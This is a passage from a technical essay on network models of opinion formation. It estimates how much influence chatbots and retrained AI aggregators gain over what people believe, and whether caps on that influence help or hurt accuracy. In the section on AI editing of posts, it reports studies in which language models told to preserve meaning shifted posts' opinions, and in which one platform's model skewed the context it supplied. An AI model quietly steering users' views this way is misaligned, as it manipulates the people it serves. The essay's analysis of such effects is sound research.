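This is the source's share in a large population (derived here). Averaging the whole column of V would also count the source's opinion of itself, which adds less than 1/n. The table gives the share for several combinations (derived here).

| Susceptibility | Direct weight 0.02 | Direct weight 0.1 | Direct weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 9% | 23% |
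| 0.7 | 4% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 47% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 66% | 91% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a direct weight of 0.1, the same chatbot has a 9% share of influence among people who are half susceptible and a 47% share among people who are nine-tenths susceptible. A survey that measured only how much people rely on the chatbot would find no difference between the two groups.

At each person, the random walk ends in that person's starting opinion with probability 1 − a and in the source with probability aβ. Otherwise it moves to another person with the same probabilities. The ratio of the source's share to everyone else's combined share is therefore aβ to 1 − a. When susceptibility a is high, 1 − a is small, so even a small β can give the source a large share. To keep the source's share under a cap of c, the direct weight β must be at most c(1 − a)/(a(1 − c)). For a cap of 0.1,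 this limit is 0.11 at a susceptibility of 0.5, 0.012 at 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.99 (derived here).

A cap on each chatbot's share does not cap the combined influence of several chatbots that make the same error. If people with a susceptibility of 0.9 give each of two chatbots a direct weight of 0.1, each has a share of 0.09/(0.1 + 0.18), or 32%, and together they have 64% (derived here).

People differ in susceptibility, and the average doesn't always determine the chatbot's share of influence. Suppose half of a population has a susceptibility of 0.9 and the other half 0.3, and everyone gives the chatbot a direct weight of 0.1. If people talk to everybody equally, only the average susceptibility of 0.6 matters, and the chatbot's share is 13%. If people talk only within their own half, the chatbot has 47% of the influence in one half and 4% in the other, which averages 26% (derived here). Dividing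 the population doubles the chatbot's overall share, even though everyone still gives it the same direct weight.

For this reason an inspector may want a figure for each person as well as an average. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) fixes a chosen source's opinion at 1, sets all other starting opinions to 0, and calculates where each person's opinion settles. The results equal the source's column of V if it is a chatbot, which is already stubborn, but are higher for an ordinary person, because the method makes that person stubborn first. Bob's effect on Ann, for example, would rise from 0.25 to 0.33 (derived here). A regulator who compares a chatbot with human commentators should therefore use the same measure for both.

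### AI systems that edit what people write

An AI system can have a large share of influence even if nobody asks for its opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) models people who follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule while an AI system rewrites or explains every post before others read it. In the simplest version of the model, the system moves each expressed opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards its own neutral point. This is mathematically the same as giving everybody an extra, invisible neighbour who always holds that neutral opinion.

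If everyone has the same susceptibility, the system's share follows the formula above, with β as the fraction by which it shifts each post. A system that shifts each post by 5% would have 5% of the influence when susceptibility is 0.5, and 31% when it is 0.9 (derived here). Each edit could be too small for the writer to object to.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested whether language models make such edits. They had nine models draft or improve posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. All the models shifted opinions in particular directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts in favour of every topic tested except atheism. The direction can also depend on the platform's instructions. The researchers audited the feature that explains posts on X and found that its model, Grok, more often supplied context agreeing with a post about abortion when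 the post was pro-life. They traced this to one guideline that X had given the model.

### Are language models really stubborn?

The formula assumes that the source never changes its view and that the people around it average their views with those they hear. Experiments give some support to both assumptions in conversations between people and models, but much less in conversations among models alone.

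In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mixed groups of people and language models described an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners over 40 rounds. The models adapted to their partners, so they were not fully stubborn, but people changed their behaviour more. Where models made up at least a third of the group, people moved towards the models' language more than the models moved towards theirs. In groups that were one-third models, the researchers then told the models to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. The models' influence on the concepts in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the wording, more than doubled, while the group's agreement fell by 9.6%. More stubbornness brought more influence, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts, and a developer can evidently change how stubborn a model is with a prompt.

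Populations made up entirely of models behave differently. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports experiments in which up to a tenth of the agents never changed their opinions. Under DeGroot updating, these stubborn agents would determine everyone's final opinion, but the average final opinion moved by at most 0.15 and the population split. With stubborn agents present, the rate of consensus fell from 100% to 0% for Llama, from 91.4% to 9.9% for Mistral and from 90.7% to 25.9% for Gemma 2. In both DeGroot updating and the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a revised opinion always lies within the range of the opinions that went into it. The models' revisions went outside that range, and each model drifted in its own direction. The formula for S therefore gives a reasonable first estimate for people who consult a chatbot, but not for chatbots that consult one another.

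### Influence after a fixed number of rounds

Another way to avoid a share of 1 is to measure influence after a fixed number of rounds, since large populations seldom talk until they agree. Bullo and colleagues measure influence after k rounds by multiplying together k copies of the table of weights and averaging each column. Each column's average is the weight of one person's starting opinion in the group's average opinion after k rounds. They cite an experiment on crowds that ran for exactly two rounds.

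A chatbot with a direct weight of 0.02 has an influence of 9.6% after five rounds of DeGroot updating and 11.4% after six (derived here). It would exceed a 10% cap in the sixth round, although nothing about the chatbot or its users had changed. A rule based on this measure has to specify the number of rounds, and a round has no natural length. Members of a group chat may exchange opinions several times an hour, while relatives may do so once a month.

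A source's influence can be low after one round and much higher after the next. Bullo and colleagues show this with a two-layer network, which can be adapted to a chatbot. Suppose 100 columnists each give half of their weight to the chatbot and half to their readers. Each columnist has 100 readers, who adopt the columnist's opinion completely. After one round, the chatbot has influenced only the columnists, and its influence on the average opinion is 0.5%. After two rounds, its influence has reached the readers through the columnists and is 50% (derived here). Counting only the people who use the chatbot would miss almost all of that influence.

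### Who hears of something first

The measures so far assume that everyone starts with an opinion. On a new drug or an unfamiliar financial product, most people have none. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) extends DeGroot updating to this case. A few people, the seeds, start with independent information, and everyone else starts with none. People ignore neighbours who have no opinion yet. Someone without an opinion adopts the first one they hear, or the average if they hear several at once, and from then on averages as usual.

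A seed's influence then depends mainly on how many people hear of the matter through it first. Its share is close to the fraction of all links in the network that belong to those people. This is an approximation because some people hear from two seeds at about the same time, but it is very accurate if there are few of them.

Suppose everyone has the same number of friends, and 60% of people first learn of a new drug from a chatbot that they never consult about it again. If the rest hear of the drug elsewhere before the discussion starts, the chatbot's share is 60%, even though its direct weight is zero once the discussion starts. The share is larger if the people the chatbot reaches are well connected. If a tenth of the population has 50 friends each and everyone else has 10, a chatbot that reaches only the well-connected tenth has a share of 5/14, or 36% (derived here).

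A source can have an extreme share even in a network where nobody is prominent. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019, working-paper version) describes a large ring of people with a branching tree inside it, whose outer branches connect to the ring at regular intervals. Nobody has more than three neighbours, so if everyone started with an opinion, all the shares would be tiny and the crowd would be wise. If only a few people, called seeds, start with an opinion, nearly all of them land on the ring, far from the tree. The first opinion to reach the tree crosses it quickly, comes out at all the other connections and spreads around the ring before the other seeds' opinions have travelled far. The most influential seed is therefore the one that happens to start closest to a connection. The paper calls it a belief dictator, because its expected share approaches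 1 as the network grows.

Real networks seem to be much less fragile. In simulations on the networks of 75 Indian villages, the final opinion lost 22.4% of the available information on average, so ten independent signals were worth about 7.8. The loss rose to 34.4% when the seeds were close together, because neighbouring seeds compete to inform the same people. It also varied between villages. In the working paper, where the average loss was 21.6%, a quarter of villages lost about a third or more, and another quarter lost 13% or less.

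People mostly ask chatbots about things they have already heard of, so a chatbot's first-contact share should be low. An AI-written news summary sent to everyone's phone each morning could have a very high first-contact share, even if its readers trust it no more than they trust the chatbot.

### What each measure implies for one chatbot

The measures can give completely different results for the same system. The table shows the results for a chatbot to which everyone gives a direct weight of 0.1, and compares them with a cap of 0.2 (derived here).

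| Measure | Chatbot's influence | Meets a cap of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct weight | 10% | Yes |
| DeGroot updating, long run | 100% | No |
| DeGroot updating, five rounds | 41% | No |
| Friedkin–Johnsen model, susceptibility 0.5 | 9% | Yes |
| Friedkin–Johnsen model, susceptibility 0.9 | 47% | No |
| First contact | Fraction of links held by people who first hear of the matter from it | Depends on the topic |

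For a familiar question on which people consult the chatbot repeatedly, the Friedkin–Johnsen share is the most suitable, since it counts second-hand influence without assuming that people forget what they knew. But the verdict depends on susceptibility, which an inspector would have to estimate from data. For breaking news, first contact matters more. If there is a deadline, such as an election, influence should be measured after a fixed number of rounds. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the chatbot has reached a fraction 1 − (a(1 − β))ᵗ of its long-run share after t rounds. At a susceptibility of 0.9, five rounds of discussion before polling day would give it 31% of the influence instead of 47% (derived here). All of these figures assume that the developer does not retrain the chatbot on what people have come to believe.

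## An AI system that learns from the people it advises

Developers retrain chatbots partly on text from people who have already consulted one. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a system to DeGroot updating. The system's output responds to what people believe, so it is not a stubborn source, and its influence share stays below 1 even if everybody relies on it.

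### The model

As in Golub and Jackson's model, each person starts with one independent, unbiased signal and receives no new evidence later. Here all the signals are also equally good. The AI system, which the paper calls an aggregator, has no information of its own. In each round it takes an average of people's current opinions, using training weights αⱼ that add up to 1. The weights may be unequal because some groups write more or are more visible online, or because the developer has chosen to count some groups more heavily. The aggregator's output y then moves part of the way towards this average:

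y(t + 1) = ρ y(t) + (1 − ρ) Σⱼ αⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here ρ is the fraction of the old output that survives each update, and has nothing to do with the correlation ρ between errors. A higher ρ means slower updating. People average what they hear from each other with what they hear from the aggregator:

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + βᵢ y(t)

The reliance βᵢ is person i's direct weight on the aggregator. The aggregator's first output is the training-weighted average of the starting opinions. People hear it after one round of discussion among themselves.

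If the original network would reach agreement, the enlarged one does too, as long as ρ and every βᵢ lie strictly between 0 and 1. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between the final opinion and the plain average of all the signals, which is the best estimate when the signals are equally good. The aggregator improves learning if it makes this gap smaller than it would be without AI.

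### Whose opinions reach the final answer

The paper's first theorem gives the final opinion for any network W:

x* = (α + zW) x(0) / (1 + Σⱼ zⱼ), where z = (1 − ρ) α (I − (I − B)W)⁻¹

Here α is the row of training weights, and B is a table with the reliances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The formula is easier to read if everyone has the same reliance β. Let C be the aggregator's centrality, meaning its share when the share equation includes the aggregator as one more member of the network. The aggregator gives itself a weight of ρ and receives β from everyone else, so C = ρC + β(1 − C), and therefore

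C = β / (β + 1 − ρ)

At β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the centrality is 50%. It falls to about 17% as ρ approaches 0. The theorem then becomes (derived here)

x* = C αx(0) + (1 − C) Σₖ β(1 − β)ᵏ⁻¹ αWᵏx(0), with k = 1, 2, 3, …

The first part is the training-weighted average of people's starting opinions. The second is the training-weighted average of the opinions they would have held after k rounds of discussion without AI, averaged over values of k. The mean of k is 1/β. With the figures above, half of the final opinion comes from what people thought at the start, and half from what they would have thought after an average of five rounds.

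Every term contains the training weights, so the aggregator affects the outcome through how it weights people's opinions. If the developer set these weights equal to people's existing influence shares, both parts would equal the final opinion without AI. The aggregator would then not change the group's final opinion, even with a centrality of 50% (derived here).

### A majority and a minority

To study the choice of weights, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population into two groups, or islands. The majority is π times as large as the minority, and two members of the same group are h times as likely to be linked as two members of different groups. From here on, α without a subscript is the total training weight on the majority.

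Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and h is 5. A majority member then has 11 links for every 7 that a minority member has. The degree rule gives the majority 22/29, or 76%, of all influence, although it makes up 67% of the population. The paper measures the learning gap as the difference between these two percentages.

The table shows the majority's weight in the final opinion for three choices of training weight, when β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.8 (derived here). The ideal is 66.7% in every row.

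| Segregation h | No AI | α = 90% | α = 67% | α = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68.0% | 72.5% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 75.9% | 79.6% | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| 100 | 79.8% | 87.3% | 70.2% | 50.7% |

With equal reliance, a training weight above π²/(π² + 1) always widens the gap, and the gap grows as the groups become more segregated. This threshold is 80% here, which is also the largest share that segregation alone could give this majority.

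Favouring the minority has less predictable effects. If α is below a half and reliance is low enough, the aggregator helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. In a well-mixed society the majority dominates only slightly, so the 40% weight overcorrects. At h = 5 the weight almost exactly cancels the majority's advantage. At h = 100 the groups barely talk to each other, so discussion hardly dilutes the training weights and the aggregator overcorrects again.

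For any known society, some range of training weights helps. At h = 5, β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, the range is 46% to 76%, and the best weight is 61%, slightly below the majority's share of the population (derived here).

The learning gap measures fair representation better than it measures error. Every signal in the model is independent and unbiased, so in a large population both groups are right on average, and the final opinion is close to the truth whichever group dominates. With 2,000 people in the majority and 1,000 in the minority, the effective number of sources is still about 2,890 out of 3,000 when the majority has 76% of the weight (derived here). The loss would be serious if the members of each group shared an error, as people who read the same newspapers might, but the model rules this out.

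### Why fast retraining is fragile

A developer rarely knows exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on its system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that improve learning for every h between two limits and every level of reliance above 0 and below 1 in either group. Their second theorem states that an interval of weights passes this test when ρ is above a threshold, while below it the passing weights have a total length of zero on the scale from 0 to 1.

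The theorem requires the lower limit on h to exceed 2π and the upper limit to exceed 20π, so it covers only wide ranges that include extreme segregation. The proof shows that the threshold is at least 0.5. It is about 0.98 (derived here from the paper's formulas) when the majority is twice the size of the minority and h ranges from 5 to 41. An aggregator at that threshold takes about 34 rounds to lose half of an old output.

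The paper explains that a fast aggregator closely follows opinions that segregation has already distorted, then feeds the distortion back to the population. Its formulas show that unequal reliance on the aggregator also matters. If both groups rely on it equally, setting α to the majority's share of the population narrows the gap at any updating speed and any level of segregation. Discussion moves the majority's weight from its population share towards its existing influence share, but never past it (derived here).

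With unequal reliance this no longer works, because people who use the aggregator hear less from their own group. Suppose h = 5 and updating is very fast. If only the minority uses the aggregator, minority members reinforce one another less, and the training weight on the majority has to be below 46% to make up for this. If the majority relies on it almost completely and the minority hardly at all, the weight has to be between 62% and 85%, so no weight works in both cases. With slower updating (ρ = 0.8), any weight between 59% and 64% works for every pattern of reliance (derived here). A developer could therefore retrain quickly and still improve learning if it knew who was using its system, but would otherwise have to retrain slowly.

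### Local and global aggregators

A developer could also build several specialised, or local, aggregators. The paper considers two topics and two groups, each with first-hand information about only one topic, as a fishing town might know about fish stocks and a hospital district about infections. Each local aggregator learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator.

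If a single global aggregator replaces the local aggregators, learning gets worse on at least one topic. The global aggregator uses the same training weights for both topics, so it gives the majority's opinion as much weight on the minority's topic, where the majority knows nothing, as on the majority's own topic. As a result, its two learning gaps always add up to 1, while those of the local aggregators add up to less than 1.

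In the table, the majority is again twice as large as the minority, h is 5 and ρ is 0.8. Each group relies 0.2 on its own local aggregator and 0.1 on the other group's, or 0.2 on a single global aggregator if they share one (derived here).

| Arrangement | Gap on the majority's topic | Gap on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.10 | 0.37 |
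| Global, learns only from the majority | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Global, learns only from the minority | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The global aggregator can beat the local one on a single topic, but only by doing very badly on the other.

This comparison depends heavily on two assumptions. First, a global system must weight people identically on every topic. The result would not apply to a language model that gave more weight to doctors on infections and to fishermen on fish. Second, people who know nothing about a topic start with an opinion of zero, and everyone else averages in that zero as if it were information. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, people ignore neighbours who have no opinion yet. Under that rule, only informed opinions would enter the average, and the gap on both topics would be zero even without an aggregator (derived here).

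### What a cap on centrality would do

Applying the share equation to a retraining system gives its centrality, C. The table shows how C depends on reliance and updating speed (derived here).

| Reliance β | ρ near 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 9% | 20% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 29% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 71% | 96% |

Slower retraining raises centrality because the aggregator keeps its past output longer. As ρ approaches 1, centrality approaches 100%, the same as for a chatbot whose parameters never change.

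A cap on centrality therefore pushes developers towards faster retraining, while the paper's test of robust improvement is easier to pass with slower retraining. At a reliance of 0.2, a cap of 0.5 requires ρ to be at most 0.8. In the example with h between 5 and 41, robust improvement is possible only if ρ is at least about 0.98, and at that speed the centrality is 91%. The 0.5 cap and the test can both be met only if reliance is no more than about 0.02. A cap of 0.1 cannot be met at a reliance of 0.2, because no retraining speed brings the centrality below 17% (derived here).

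Adding a source with high centrality can even make a crowd more accurate. In the large star network, the hub has a third of all influence and the effective number of sources is 9. Suppose everyone, including the hub, gives a weight of 0.2 to an aggregator that learns equally from everybody, with ρ at 0.8. The aggregator's centrality is 50%, but the hub's share of the final opinion falls to 18%, and the effective number of sources rises to about 31 (derived here). A centrality cap of 40% would prohibit this aggregator.

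Like any influence share, centrality measures how much of an error in the aggregator's first output reaches the final opinion, so slower retraining makes such an error more damaging. If an error enters at every retraining, however, faster retraining does more damage. Suppose the training data always make the average opinion look higher than it is by an amount b. In the long run, the group's opinion then drifts upwards by C(1 − ρ)b per round. At a reliance of 0.2, this is 0.10b when retraining is slow (ρ = 0.8) and 0.17b when it is fast (ρ near 0) (derived here). An inspector would need to know which kind of error to expect before judging whether slow or fast retraining was more dangerous.

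A source can also gain influence that few people would notice through the aggregator's training weights. Its share of the final opinion is at least the centrality, C, times its training weight. If the centrality is 50% and one newspaper has 40% of the training weight, the newspaper has at least a fifth of the influence, even if hardly anybody reads it (derived here). A cap that applied to the newspaper as well as to the AI system would detect this, but only if the developer disclosed the weights.

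### When the AI adds errors or people keep learning

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) studies an AI system that introduces its own errors. It tracks the size of the average error in society and in the AI's output, rather than opinions themselves. Each round, people pass errors to each other and take in some from the AI, while fact-checking and forgetting remove part of both. The AI then learns from the average error in society.

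Let m be the fraction of society's error that survives a round through human communication, and b the fraction of the AI's error that enters society. Errors die out if m + b is below 1 and can grow without limit if it is above 1. Retraining speed affects only how fast this happens. Suppose a fifth of people's information comes from AI, checking removes a tenth of all errors, and sharing on social media amplifies errors by a factor of 1.2. Then m is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.864 and b is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Their sum is 1.044, so errors grow. A filter that removed about a quarter of the AI's error before publication would stop the growth. Without amplification, m + b could never exceed 0.9 in this example, so the AI alone would not make errors grow without limit (derived here).

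The aggregator model also gives each person only one signal. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that an early mistake may persist even when people keep receiving new evidence. In its model, people observe the truth with some noise in every round and report their beliefs to an AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and in the next round the AI learns from their inflated confidence.

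With N − 1 people and one AI, the outcome depends on λ₁, the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂, the weight each person gives to the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is above 1, the group settles on a false belief with certainty. Confidence in old evidence then grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a constant rate and soon counts for almost nothing. With 100 people, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. DeGroot updating has no such threshold because the weights always add to 1, so it may understate the danger when people grow more confident each time they hear their own view repeated.

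Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, although in some cases it rose over time. The timing fits a loop in which models absorb users' views and repeat them back to users, but a new version can also change who uses a chatbot and what for.

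People may also gather less evidence when good advice is easy to get. The aggregator model leaves this out, because it gives people the same signals whether or not they use AI. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that sufficiently accurate AI recommendations can discourage so much human learning that a society's general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still gets good personal advice. Neither a cap on centrality nor better training weights would prevent this, because both only redistribute influence among the signals that people still collect.

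The theorems on training weights and local aggregators apply to two groups whose members average opinions linearly and end in full agreement. They do not cover people who hold on to their starting opinions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, or rival AI systems, whose errors may be correlated. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that later work study several global aggregators with different training weights, and people who choose how much to rely on each. They also propose experiments to test whether changing the training weights affects real groups as the model predicts.

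## When a cap would make a crowd less accurate

The theorem that a crowd cannot be wise when one source has a large share of influence assumes that people start with independent, unbiased signals, get no later evidence, and average what they hear. Under those assumptions, a very large crowd has little to gain from any one source. But people in real crowds often make the same mistake, and a well-informed source may then need a large share of influence to correct it.

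### The best share for one source

Suppose a source has a share s of the final opinion and everyone else together has 1 − s. Let v be the source's expected squared error, and u that of the average the crowd would reach without it. If the two errors are unrelated, so that their product averages zero, the final opinion has an expected squared error of

s²v + (1 − s)²u

The derivative is 2sv − 2(1 − s)u, which is zero at the best share (derived here):

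s* = u / (u + v)

The source's best share of influence depends on how accurate it is compared with the crowd's average, not with a typical member. Suppose individuals have independent errors of about 10 and the source has a typical error of 2, so v is 4 and u is 100/n for a crowd of n people. The best share is then 71% in a crowd of 10, 20% in a crowd of 100, 2.4% in a crowd of 1,000 and 0.25% in a crowd of 10,000. A 10% cap reduces accuracy only if the crowd has fewer than 225 people (derived here).

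A cap can make a small group much less accurate. In an example from the 2022 paper on crowds by Tian and colleagues, four people have error variances of 3, 24, 20 and 2. With equal shares, the final opinion has a variance of 3.06. The best shares are inversely proportional to each person's error variance. They are 36%, 5%, 5% and 54%, and they reduce the variance of the final opinion to 1.08. A cap of 25% would force equal shares and nearly triple that variance, while a cap of 40% would raise it only to 1.24 (derived here).

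Groups can also give their experts too much influence. Tian and colleagues prove that giving more accurate members larger shares makes a group more accurate than equal shares would, provided the shares are no more than proportional to accuracy. Giving one person all the influence beats equal shares only if that person's variance is below the group's average variance divided by the number of members. That means less than a tenth of the average in a group of ten, and less than a millionth in a city of a million.

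A crowd may settle on good shares of influence by itself if people say how sure they are. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan, 2018) models people who pass on their confidence along with their opinions and combine what they hear by Bayes' rule, as if every report were independent. A person's influence then depends on both their network position and the quality of their information. Suppose 101 people have equally good positions, and one has a signal 100 times as precise as anyone else's. If beliefs follow bell curves and nobody has prior information, that person gets half of the influence, which is the share that makes the crowd most accurate. But listeners can't check the stated confidence. If that person overstated their precision fourfold, their share would rise to 80% (derived here).

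### When the crowd shares a bias

If everyone makes the same mistake, adding people does not reduce u. Suppose a large crowd is 5 too high on average, so u is about 25, while the source is unbiased and has a typical error of 2, so v is 4. The best share for the source is 25/29, or 86%, which gives an expected squared error of 3.45. A 10% cap raises this to 0.01 × 4 + 0.81 × 25 = 20.29. The typical error rises from 1.9 to 4.5, which is almost as bad as ignoring the source. These figures and those in the table are derived here.

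| Crowd's shared error | Best share for the source | Typical error at the best share | Typical error under a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 86% | 1.86 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 96% | 1.96 | 9.00 |

A 10% cap starts to reduce accuracy once the crowd's typical error exceeds a third of the source's. Once the crowd's squared error is more than 1.22 times the source's, the capped crowd is less accurate than if everyone copied the source (derived here).

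Crowds do make errors this large. The crowd that misjudged the number of pages in a book would have been much more accurate if it had copied its best member, but the experimenters could identify that member only because they knew the answer.

The calculation also assumes that the source's error is unrelated to the crowd's, but a chatbot trained on the crowd's writing may have picked up its bias. If w is the average product of the two errors, the best share becomes (u − w)/(u + v − 2w), or the nearest value between 0 and 1. A chatbot with the crowd's full bias of 5, plus random errors of about 2, should have no influence. If its bias is 4 instead, its best share is 100%, but the typical error then falls only from 5 to 4.5, and under a 10% cap it is 4.9 (derived here). A cap therefore reduces accuracy much less when the source has most of the crowd's bias.

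### Allocating influence to offset biases

Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, generalise the problem to a whole network. They take the direct weights and each person's bias as given, and look for the susceptibilities in the Friedkin–Johnsen model that bring the group's average final opinion as close as possible to the truth. They first find the best influence shares, then the susceptibilities that produce them. Suitable susceptibilities always exist if every person relies on every other, directly or through others.

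If all the biases have the same sign, the group is most accurate when the least biased people have all the influence and everyone else is fully open to persuasion. People can arrange this without knowing the truth, as long as they know which way everyone errs. If everybody overestimates, the least biased person is the one whose estimates are lowest on average. A cap rules this arrangement out. If one source is 2 too high and everybody else is 5 too high, a 10% cap leaves the group 4.7 too high instead of 2 (derived here).

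When some people's estimates are too high and others' are too low, their biases can cancel. If a crowd is 5 too high and a source is 20 too low, giving the source a 20% share of the influence removes the bias exactly. A 10% cap would leave the group 2.5 too high (derived here). With more people, there are usually many ways to balance the biases, and some don't give anyone a large share. In an example from Tian, Sheng and colleagues, five people have biases of −2, 5, 3, −6 and 1. One solution gives one person 35% of the influence, but another gives nobody more than 22%. A 25% cap would allow the second solution, so the group could still remove its bias.

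These solutions minimise bias first and consider random error only afterwards, which can increase total error. Suppose 99 people's estimates are on average 3 too high, one person's are on average 2.9 too high, and everyone also has independent random errors with a variance of 100. Giving the slightly less biased person all the influence produces an expected squared error of 108, compared with 10 for equal shares (derived here). Tian, Sheng and colleagues defend putting bias first by arguing that a precise estimate around the wrong value is still poor, and note that their method can minimise total squared error instead.

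Balancing opposite biases also requires knowing their relative sizes. The paper suggests measuring them on questions with known answers, which works if the biases keep the same proportions on new questions. In a version without a central planner, each person needs at least one contact who errs in the opposite direction, which people in echo chambers lack.

Changing how readily some members yield to others can make a group more or less accurate, even if everyone's starting opinion stays the same. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, simulated Friedkin–Johnsen updating on a network of 3,409 Twitter users who had posted about the war in Ukraine. They made 50 users either completely stubborn or completely open to persuasion. Depending on which users they chose, the mean squared error rose by up to 207.80% or fell by up to 50.62%. Finding the best set of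 users is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly, but a simple search that added one user at a time produced these effects.

The simulation is limited evidence about caps because it measures error as each user's distance from the average starting opinion and assumes that this average is unbiased. It therefore excludes the shared mistakes that make a cap reduce accuracy. The group's average also barely moved in a companion test of the same users' views on vaccination, so nearly all of the change in error came from changes in how much users disagreed.

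### When new evidence keeps arriving

Without new evidence, an influential person's error keeps affecting what the group believes. *Non-Bayesian social learning* (Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues, 2012) models people who receive a new signal in every round. Each person uses Bayes' rule to update their belief on the new signal, then averages the result with their neighbours' beliefs. Everyone eventually learns the truth, even if the most influential people have the least informative signals and no individual has enough information to work it out alone. In this setting, a cap isn't needed for long-run accuracy.

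The result requires a chain of reliance from every person to every other, so other people's opinions must affect even the most influential source. They don't affect a chatbot with fixed parameters. Suppose that in each round, new evidence moves people's opinions a fraction g = 0.05 of the way to the truth, and they then average, giving the chatbot a direct weight of β = 0.1. They average in the same chatbot answer every round, even as new evidence arrives, so its long-run weight is β/(β + (1 − β)g), or 69%.

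If the developer retrains the chatbot on people's opinions, and a fifth of its output changes each round, both the people and the chatbot reach the truth. The remaining error halves about every 24 rounds, compared with every 14 without the chatbot (derived here). This assumes that people do not mistake the chatbot's repetition of their own views for new evidence, a mistake that can lock in a false belief.

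Influence still affects how fast people learn. According to Jadbabaie and Molavi's *Foundations of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, if people's signals differ in quality but are otherwise comparable, learning is fastest when the best-informed people are the most central. If everybody has information that the others need, learning is faster when the people with the best signals are at the edge of the network. A cap on the best-informed source could therefore slow learning in the first case and speed it up in the second.

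### Updating rules that resist a stubborn source

Another way to limit a source's influence is to change how people update their opinions. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) first shows that small errors in perception can make DeGroot updating fail. If one person slightly misperceives their neighbours' opinions, suitable errors can move everyone's opinion to any value. If everyone hears each opinion as slightly higher than it is, opinions rise forever.

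Their remedy is for people to round the opinions they hear to the nearest multiple of 1/m, average them, and round the result. In a tie, people choose the value closer to their current opinion. The first rounding removes any misperception smaller than half a step, and the second stops small changes from spreading.

For example, suppose people on a large grid each average their eight neighbours' opinions and round to the nearest tenth. Everyone starts at 0.5 except one stubborn person, who stays at 0. That person's neighbours get an average of 0.4375, which rounds to 0.4. People one step further out have at most three neighbours at 0.4, so their average is at least 0.4625, which rounds back to 0.5. The stubborn person therefore changes only eight people's opinions (derived here). Under ordinary DeGroot updating, without rounding, the whole grid would end at 0.

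Amir and colleagues prove that in some networks, all but a limited number of people almost certainly end up close to the truth, even if a limited number of members are stubborn or hostile. Finer steps make the others more accurate but let each stubborn person affect a wider area of the network. The proof requires a limit on how many neighbours anyone has, and that the number of people within a given distance not grow too quickly as the distance increases. A chatbot that everybody consults violates the first condition because everybody is its neighbour.

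Rounding still provides some protection in that case. Suppose everyone agrees on a probability of 0.9, gives a chatbot at 0.4 a direct weight of 0.02, and rounds to the nearest hundredth. Each round pulls them down by 0.02 times the gap between their estimate and the chatbot's. Once the gap is 0.25, the pull is only half a rounding step and the tie rule keeps them where they are, so they stop at 0.65 (derived here). But if the truth is 0.4, rounding has kept the crowd from learning it. A more resistant updating rule has the same drawback as a cap, because it also makes people harder to correct when the source is right.

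### Votes instead of averages

Some groups vote on a yes-or-no question instead of averaging estimates. Häggström, Kalai and Mossel (2004), in *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, prove a counterpart of the theorem for such groups. They define a voter's effect as the probability that the right option wins when this voter chooses it, minus the probability that it wins when the voter chooses the wrong one. In a weighted majority vote, each person has a fixed number of votes and the option with more votes wins. If each person is right with probability p above a half and nobody's effect exceeds δ, the group is right with probability at least

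1 − δp(1 − p)/(p − ½)

With p at 0.6, the bound is 97.6% if no effect exceeds 0.01, and 76% if no effect exceeds 0.1 (derived here). The bound doesn't require independent votes, so it supports a cap under weaker assumptions than those of the theorem on averages.

But the guarantee holds only for weighted majorities. Häggström and colleagues show that under any other rule that treats the two options alike and never penalises an option for gaining votes, a group can be wrong every time even though each member is more likely to be right than wrong and has an effect of zero.

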